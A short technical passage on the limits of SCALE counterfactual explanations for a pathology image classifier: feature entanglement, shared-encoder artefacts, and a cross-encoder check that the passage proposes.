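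A successful counterfactual shows that a change is enough to alter the prediction. It doesn't show that the original prediction depended on the same feature, because SCALE chooses the concept for its association with the class rather than its role in the model. The change also affects more than one feature. Qin and colleagues found that adjusting a single concept value often damaged the image, so they shift the whole embedding towards the examples, which also brings in anything else those examples share.

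The image generator and the classifier both work from the same encoder's embeddings. An edited image could therefore carry traces that the encoder picks up but a pathologist can't see, and these might change the prediction. Running the edited slides through a classifier with a different encoder would test this. If the prediction still changed, the visible change in the tissue would be a more likely cause.
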